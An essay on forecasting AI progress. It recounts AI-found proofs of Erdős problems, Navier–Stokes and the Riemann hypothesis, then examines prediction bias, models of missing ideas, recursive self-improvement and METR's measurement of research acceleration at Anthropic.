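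### Two of the solutions

The oldest problem Astra solved, number 1 on Bloom's site, dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of a given size.

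Call the largest number *N* and the size of the set *n*. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, including the empty one, and their totals must be different whole numbers from 0 to at most *nN*. Therefore

$$nN + 1 \ge 2^{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad N \ge \frac{2^{n}-1}{n}$$

Erdős and Leo Moser improved this bound by the 1950s, replacing the *n* in the denominator with roughly its square root. In the other direction, starting at 1 and doubling each time gives a set whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ, and in 1998 Tom Bohman reduced the largest member to 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not fall below some fixed limit above zero.

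Astra showed that he was wrong and that the percentage can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough. It built a series of ever larger matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants shrink toward zero. A determinant measures how much a matrix stretches or squeezes volume. Each matrix had further properties that let Astra turn it into a set with different totals. The proof does not show how large the set has to be. Bloom found the construction more natural in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and sketched it that way.

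Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, is easier to follow. The conjecture concerns a network of *n* points, some of them joined by lines. Two joined points are called neighbours, and a tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture states that if the points have more than *k* − 2 neighbours on average, the network contains every possible tree with *k* points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and one survey called it one of the most tantalising problems in its field.

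Astra considered every order of the network's points and counted the neighbours of the first point in each. Averaged over all the orders, this count equals the average number of neighbours per point. Astra then built up a tree with *k* points step by step to prove that this average cannot be more than *k* − 2 if the network lacks that tree. So a network with a higher average must contain every tree with *k* points.

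Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Astra found it in one of three attempts, in 20 hours and for $363. This is good evidence for part of Russell's argument, because specialists had missed a fairly simple solution for 64 years. But the proof that Bloom considers the hardest of the five will take him and others some time to understand.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

A week after Epoch published its test, OpenAI announced a much more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Engineers use the equations constantly, but since the 1930s nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

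OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite, in a swirl that tightens and stretches as it spins faster. On 1 September OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, using a new, unreleased model. About 100 agents first settled a related question for fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

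If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, their work would have added up to about 100 years, slightly longer than the problem had been open. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Few specialists would have called the problem impossible by then. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build such a flow from infinitely many smooth layers. The remaining difficulty was that the outside force on the fluid became irregular once they combined the layers. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin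 Hairer says everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

Another team was close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made slow progress with AI models for most of a year. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved a version of the result for fluids without friction. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about the pair. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied using their work. The company concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

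The 88 hours came after about ten years in which human mathematicians had changed their minds about the answer and found most of a method. In that respect they resemble the weeks after the discovery of fission, when several physicists independently thought of a chain reaction. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed the last step themselves, so it was not routine.

### What mathematicians have checked

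OpenAI's Lean code compiles, and mathematicians generally believe that the result is correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the accompanying 166-page paper was "not written for humans". On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the written proof needs to be checked separately, because the Lean code does not verify it.

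On the same day, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without might contain errors. Nobody could read them all quickly. The count also varies, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three further results and released the output for two of them. The third concerns the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems. OpenAI gave that 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they publish it, so outsiders cannot yet judge the claim.

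### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a set whose locations are known, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but checking individual zeros cannot prove it because there are infinitely many.

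Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026. As with Fermi's 10%, one event does not refute that forecast, but it missed in the same direction as the forecasts about MATH and the Olympiad. We should allow for some selection bias, since people write more about forecasts that fail spectacularly.

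Only one Millennium problem had been solved in the 26 years before September 2026. By AI Impacts' method, two more solutions within three months put the count about 50 years ahead of trend. However, one earlier solution is a very poor basis for a trend, and the count could not include other progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, 2050 was too late a date even for people working without AI.

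Alpöge released his proof as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed that the code compiled, that several independent programs accepted every step, and that the theorem it proved was word for word the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The last point matters because Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended.

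"How long did it take?" has several answers for each of these problems:

| | Erdős problem 1 | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | 95 years | about 90 years | 167 years |
| Time to find a proof | 27 hours, including the Lean version | 88 hours | about 40 days |
| Time to verify it by computer | Part of the same run | 17 hours, including writing the Lean version | One day after release |
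| Human understanding | Informal sketch | Written proof and Lean proof differ | Unfinished guide |

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) says Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on 6 October, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to 15 November, 40 days later. One of the checking programs took about 28 minutes and another about 3 minutes.

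How long the problem had been open turned out to be a poor guide to how much work was left. For most of the 167 years, nobody had tools like these, and probably few mathematicians spent their whole careers on the problem. The same caution applies to estimates like Brooks's if they measure the remaining work by decades of failure.

Understanding is the slowest part, and it now comes after verification instead of before. Mathematicians used to check a proof by following its ideas. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered parts of his own proof, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) quotes him warning that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) successfully checked the code himself and began a guide for human readers. By 22 November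 the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Their fluid reaches infinite speed without the smooth outside force that OpenAI's needs, though the official problem allows such a force. Five days later they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, so this claim is much less secure than the one about the Riemann hypothesis.

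The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require a proof to be published, at least two years to pass and mathematicians to generally accept the proof before it considers awarding the prize.

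## How to forecast progress that may come in jumps

A forecaster who wants to learn from old predictions has to ask which of them people still repeat. Rutherford's denial is famous because it failed. Predictions about the date of a breakthrough can turn out in four ways, and most stories about mistaken experts come from the top left of this table:

| | It came within about ten years | It did not |
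|---|---|---|
| **Said it would not come soon** | Rutherford on atomic power, 1933; Wilbur Wright on powered flight, 1901 | Most computer scientists in a 1970s survey on human-level AI |
| **Said it would come soon** | Hiroshi Yamashita on superhuman Go programs, 2011 | The researchers at the Dartmouth conference on AI, 1956 |

One of the Wright brothers told the other that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In a 1970s survey, most computer scientists thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, so hardly anyone mentions the survey. Some early predictions about AI were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. According to a talk by Armstrong, the Dartmouth researchers expected to get most of the way to human-level AI in a few months. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limits.

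An example with invented numbers shows how much selective retelling can distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose experts make 1,000 denials and 20 turn out to be wrong. If people retell half of the wrong ones but only one in 200 of those that held, about ten wrong denials and five correct ones will be retold. Someone who knows only those fifteen stories will think that two in three denials fail, when the true figure is one in fifty.

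### A record of 95 predictions

One remedy is to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range.

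The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala class as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern, so newer forecasters did not seem to have found a better method. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the person's expected life, so that idea looks wrong.

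The paper's best-known result, which Brooks cited in 2014, was that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. That result came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a date, and counted the predictions based on expert intuition as the experts' predictions. Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The two men accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

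| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the optimism of those who work on it may not come from knowing more.

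The database can't test Russell's argument about denials. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so predictions that it was centuries away could not yet have been proved wrong. Only predictions that named too early a date could have failed.

### Experts close to a breakthrough

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that even experts who are very close to a breakthrough often do not see it. His examples included Wright and Fermi. Fermi had put the chance of a uranium chain reaction at 10 percent, which Yudkowsky described as 90 percent confidence that it was impossible. The two are equivalent, but Yudkowsky's wording makes the estimate sound much more like a blunder.

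Yudkowsky argues that an expert who says "fifty years" usually means that he does not see how to solve the problem, which feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have now, and the next generation of tools may make the work much easier. The date also depends on what the best-informed group knows, and most experts are not in that group.

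Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that general AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%, and he was confident that none would reach 80 or 90%. Within months a program scored up to 70%. Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel had no real model of the near future. But the forecast narrowly held, since programs did not pass 80% until 2019.

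Yudkowsky chose the stories of Wright and Fermi knowing how they ended, so his examples have the same selection problem as Russell's. Some experts do see a breakthrough coming. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, because they shared most of a method and agreed on what was missing from it. But in 1933 nobody could have said what was still needed for nuclear power. An expert's "not yet" probably deserves more weight when the expert can name the remaining steps.

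### How many ideas are missing

People who say that human-level AI could come any day and people who say that it will take decades may disagree mainly about how many ideas are missing. A simple model illustrates this, though its numbers are invented. The arrival rate, *r*, is the chance per year that somebody finds an idea, given that nobody has found it yet. If the rate stays constant, the chance of finding a single missing idea within *t* years is

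$$1 - e^{-rt}$$

With a rate of 20% a year, that is about 18% for the first year. Now suppose that three ideas are missing and that researchers can't start looking for one until they have found the one before. The chance of having all three within *t* years is

$$1 - e^{-rt}\left(1 + rt + \frac{(rt)^2}{2}\right)$$

At the same rate of 20% for each idea, the model gives:

| Missing ideas | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
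|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 2% | 14% | 57% |

The chance is about 160 times higher with one missing idea than with three over one year, but only about 1.3 times higher over twenty years. Two forecasters who disagree about how many ideas are missing may therefore give very different odds for next year but fairly similar odds for the next two decades.

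The number of missing ideas also determines how much warning anyone gets. If one idea is missing, the chance of solving the problem in the next year is still 18% after ten years of failure, and it stays there until somebody finds the idea. If three are missing, the chance for the coming year is 0.1% at first, but it rises to 18% once researchers have found two. A forecaster who can recognise those two discoveries will know that a solution has become much more likely.

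Forecasters usually don't know how many ideas are missing. Someone who thinks one and three missing ideas are equally likely should put the chance of success in the coming year at about 9%. After five years without success, the probability that only one idea was missing falls from 50% to about 29%. But the chance of success in the sixth year is still about 8%, because researchers may by then have found one or two of the three ideas without anyone realising it, just as Fermi's group produced fission without knowing it.

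The model leaves out a lot. If researchers can look for all three ideas at once, the chance of finding them within five years is 25% instead of 8%. The arrival rate may also change as more people join the field or AI systems help them. Doubling the rate to 40% raises the five-year chance for three ideas in sequence from 8% to 32%.

It also leaves out the work that follows an idea. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as when a video game will be released, but insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a problem that needs insight, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala accept forecasts based on grind only from people who can show that no insight is missing, and they found that many who extrapolated from computing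 power had not shown this.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell himself named four areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs. A machine would have to understand language and have common sense; build up concepts and theories over time, as scientists do; discover for itself the high-level actions that make long plans manageable, such as "get to the airport"; and manage its own thinking by deciding what is worth working out. If each area needed one idea and the ideas had to come in sequence, the model would give a 2% chance of all four arriving within five years.

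That list dates from 2019, before GPT-3. Language models have since made the first area look much less like a missing idea, and reasoning models can do at least some of what the fourth requires. Counting both as solved leaves two ideas and gives a 26% chance within five years. Someone who thinks current systems only imitate these abilities still has four ideas left and gets 2%, and the Rutherford example doesn't show which count is right.

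### Why a big industry might have fewer surprises

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad was part of a wider dispute about how often a small idea has a large effect. Christiano argues that most ideas take a lot of work to make useful, and that valuable goals attract many people, so in an industry as large as AI, somebody has probably already tried the easy tricks. The Wright brothers' success is consistent with his view, because few people were trying to build aircraft and the first ones were worth little.

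Yudkowsky agrees that progress often takes a lot of work. But he thinks a research group's core gains little from growing beyond about fifty people, so a hundred times the funding does not produce a hundred times the insight. He also doubts that every powerful invention has a slightly worse predecessor that delivers most of the benefit.

The AI cases fit Christiano's view fairly well. AlphaGo's lead came in a field where most teams were tiny. Reasoning models came from a large industry in which several groups could probably have built them, and the first group to do so was less than two years ahead on Epoch's index. These cases can't rule out Yudkowsky's view, though, because an idea that everyone has overlooked leaves no record until somebody finds it. Many able physicists, for example, missed fission for four years.

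Others in the same discussions disagreed about how much weight to give history. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, would start with about a 5% chance that a new technology suddenly has a huge effect, then revise it on learning how the technology works. He compared this to estimating whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home. Most people don't, but the estimate should rise a lot if she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the history of ships and bridges is almost no help in predicting how powerful a new kind of bomb will be, because that depends on the bomb's physics. He thought the relevant precedent for AI was human beings, whose general intelligence has already transformed the world once.

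Shah accepted that something like new physics would change his estimate, but he saw no such break between the brain and existing neural networks. This seems to be where the two men really disagree. AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year for large jumps is a reasonable starting point. A good theory of intelligence could justify moving far from that rate, but neither man had such a theory.

### Eleven arguments for a jump near human level

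In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that years of debate had changed few minds. To help, she published an AI Impacts review of eleven arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI.

The best-known argument for sudden jumps comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft, so a small improvement in an AI system might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft. Engineers who wanted that ability could probably have produced a somewhat weaker version of it with a smaller brain. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets each generation keep what earlier ones learned, rather than to much better individual minds.

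Copying can make an existing jump in AI capability larger, but it is hard to see how it could create one. Some people also expect a jump because a developer can copy a finished AI system cheaply, so one human-level system could soon become millions. But all software is cheap to copy, and a new audio player can spread to every computer without causing a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse one that was already on all of them.

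Some people expect progress to jump at a threshold in value, as when slightly better boats suddenly allow sailors to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since its power per kilogram jumped with no visible jump in power per dollar. But this argument holds only if manufacturers know the threshold exists and roughly how to reach it, so it does not apply to a discovery like fission, which nobody was paying for.

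A harder argument to dismiss is that a machine can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for the road might be vastly better than any driver at noticing bicycles. People can often benefit from a machine's strengths earlier by using it as an assistant, as drivers already do with navigation. But this doesn't work for every ability, and AI Impacts concedes that a slow human driver could not use a computer's speed.

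Grace did not find any of the arguments very compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed. The review also lists evidence that would change its conclusions, including a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure people had been trying to improve. AlphaGo and AlexNet both fell short of a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The o3 preview was far ahead of earlier language models on ARC-AGI, but probably not far ahead of the best specialised programs.

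Another item is a quantitative model showing that AI could speed up its own development very quickly. Feedback loops are common, but AI Impacts pointed out that few of them grow fast enough or for long enough to dominate everything else. In 2018 nobody had much data on whether AI's feedback loop would.

### AI research and the critical pile

People often explain this feedback by comparing AI to a pile of uranium, in which a chain reaction grows only above a critical size. Similarly, an AI system might reach a level at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

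Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned that readers confuse the comparison between AI and a nuclear pile with the atomic bomb's lead over TNT. The pile comparison is about what happens inside one device within a short time, while the bomb's lead was a jump over earlier explosives. That lead came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not from chain reactions, which chemical explosives also rely on. Grace saw no equivalent gap in AI. An AI system could therefore take off like a pile even if the history of AI contained no jump like the bomb's, and the bomb's jump is no evidence that an AI system will take off.

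Christiano doubts that AI has a sharp critical level. He guessed that even GPT-3 might improve itself without limit, given a few years of engineering and enough computing time, but that this could take billions of years. A better model would need less time. If he is right, no model is completely incapable of improving itself, and the question is whether it would do so fast enough to matter.

Economists have since worked out a condition for AI research that plays much the same part as *k*, the multiplication factor, in a pile. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given capability, *C*. Researchers improve *A* at a rate written *Ȧ*. An elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating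 without extra researchers or chips if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The second term is the feedback from AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models that help find better algorithms. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding researchers or computers. In this model, machines that can design better machines don't lead to an intelligence explosion if the total stays below 1, though I. J. Good, the mathematician who described such an explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

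Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. If the strength of this feedback loop is proportional to that percentage, it is about 0.6 of the critical value. A 1% improvement from outside the loop would then lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 0.9 of the critical value the total would be 10%, and at 1 it would grow without limit. The same sum applies to a pile with *k* below 1.

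The 9% is a rough estimate because it depends largely on people's own reports of how much AI helps them. These range from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4 times at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues think the percentage has been rising. They also say that a shortage of people, data or computers for experiments could weaken the loop again, even after it passes the critical value.

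### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR relied partly on test scores for every Anthropic model, including three unreleased ones. The line through those scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025.

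METR thought AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, slightly less than a doubling. Anthropic's position moved in the same direction. It said in a filing for its sale of shares, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it from the public report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to offer its shares to the public. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who attribute the acceleration to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computers instead. METR said it was confident that more training compute had not caused the acceleration,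 according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news story from Știrile ProTV. That does not fully answer the critics, because companies also use computers to run experiments and the AI systems that assist with them.

Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. If it had, the trend line would keep getting steeper even if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips, whereas a line that steepens once and then stays straight shows a new rate of progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the key stages of training without human help. *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November, likewise says that people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well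 as speed up.

The doubling is still a large effect. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that AI must have made research work far more than twice as fast, because it does not supply more chips or data and each new idea is harder to find than the last. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. In the arrival-rate model, doubling the rate at which an industry finds ideas quadruples its chance of finding three within five years.

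### How recent forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected particular AI achievements to come later than they did, including those on the MATH benchmark and at the Olympiad. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked about both. On average, its superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. The forecast on Metaculus had been about 8%. Knowing the field seems to have helped in the tournament, but on average the experts still thought a gold medal was unlikely.

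Forecasts of broader change are harder to score, partly because the answers depend on the wording of the question. In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines could outperform people at everything. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years when the question was about every task, but within 121 years when it was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

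Some forecasts have also moved later. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. That December, it revised its model and moved its estimated date for the full automation of coding about three years later. It had become less confident that AI would greatly speed up research before that point. METR's finding at Anthropic, eleven months later, suggests that this change may have gone too far.

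A forecaster should not make every date earlier just because forecasts of benchmark scores were too slow. Companies train for benchmarks, and a program can grade most of them. The same forecasters could predict that test scores will rise later than they do and that AI will change most jobs sooner than it does.

### Dates, ranges and triggers

A forecaster should give a wide range instead of a single year. In the table of missing ideas, for example, three missing ideas at 20% a year give an average wait of 15 years, but with an 8% chance of waiting less than five years and a 24% chance of waiting more than twenty. Uncertainty about the number of ideas widens the range further. Armstrong and Sotala also recommend breaking a forecast into parts that events can soon confirm or refute, because experts do better when they get quick feedback.

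Measured triggers can supplement the dates. A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance to act on, such as a doubled pace of progress or research gains of 15% per point on Epoch's index. Triggers work best for progress that builds on known methods. If a single unknown idea is missing, no measurement will give a warning.

Triggers may also help people who are reluctant to voice concern about AI. In the same 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described an experiment in which students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two calm actors. He thought people were reacting to AI in the same way, and that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm that made it respectable to worry. Grace (2021) replied that people often ignore real fire alarms too. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people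 stayed in their seats with smoke in the room and an alarm ringing. She thinks concern normally grows as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. An alarm may still help by giving cautious people objective evidence to defend themselves with, and a trigger that everyone has already accepted could do the same.

The trigger for a precaution has to come early enough to leave time to put the precaution in place. Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor its own AI development closely, by the time it reached its threshold. About three months after saying that it had not reached the threshold, it told investors that it might reach it imminently. A precaution that takes a year to put in place would need a trigger set well below the level at which it becomes necessary. If a company can withhold the evidence, outsiders have to trust its word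 about whether the trigger has been met.

Russell made a similar point about lead time in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long the work would take. He was answering the claim that worrying about superhuman AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

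The arrival-rate model can show that delaying preparations is dangerous even if we don't know when the missing ideas will arrive. Suppose three ideas are missing and the preparations take ten years. People who start now have a 32% chance of being too late. If they wait five years to start, the chance rises to 58%.

Early preparation will usually look like a false alarm. If superhuman AI has an 8% chance of arriving within five years, then about eleven times in twelve it won't arrive in that time. A precaution that is useful only in those five years is still worth taking if the harm it would prevent, should the AI arrive, is more than 12.5 times its cost. Some early work will be wasted, because nobody knows what the first superhuman AI will be like. Some precautions would also mean giving up large benefits. Hyperdimensional warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments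 to ban AI progress in fields such as biomedicine.

Starting without a predicted date therefore makes most sense for measures that have few downsides and would help under many forecasts, such as better security, independent measurement and research on controlling AI. A ban on a whole line of research blocks useful work even in years when no jump happens, so it makes more sense to tie a ban to a measured trigger.
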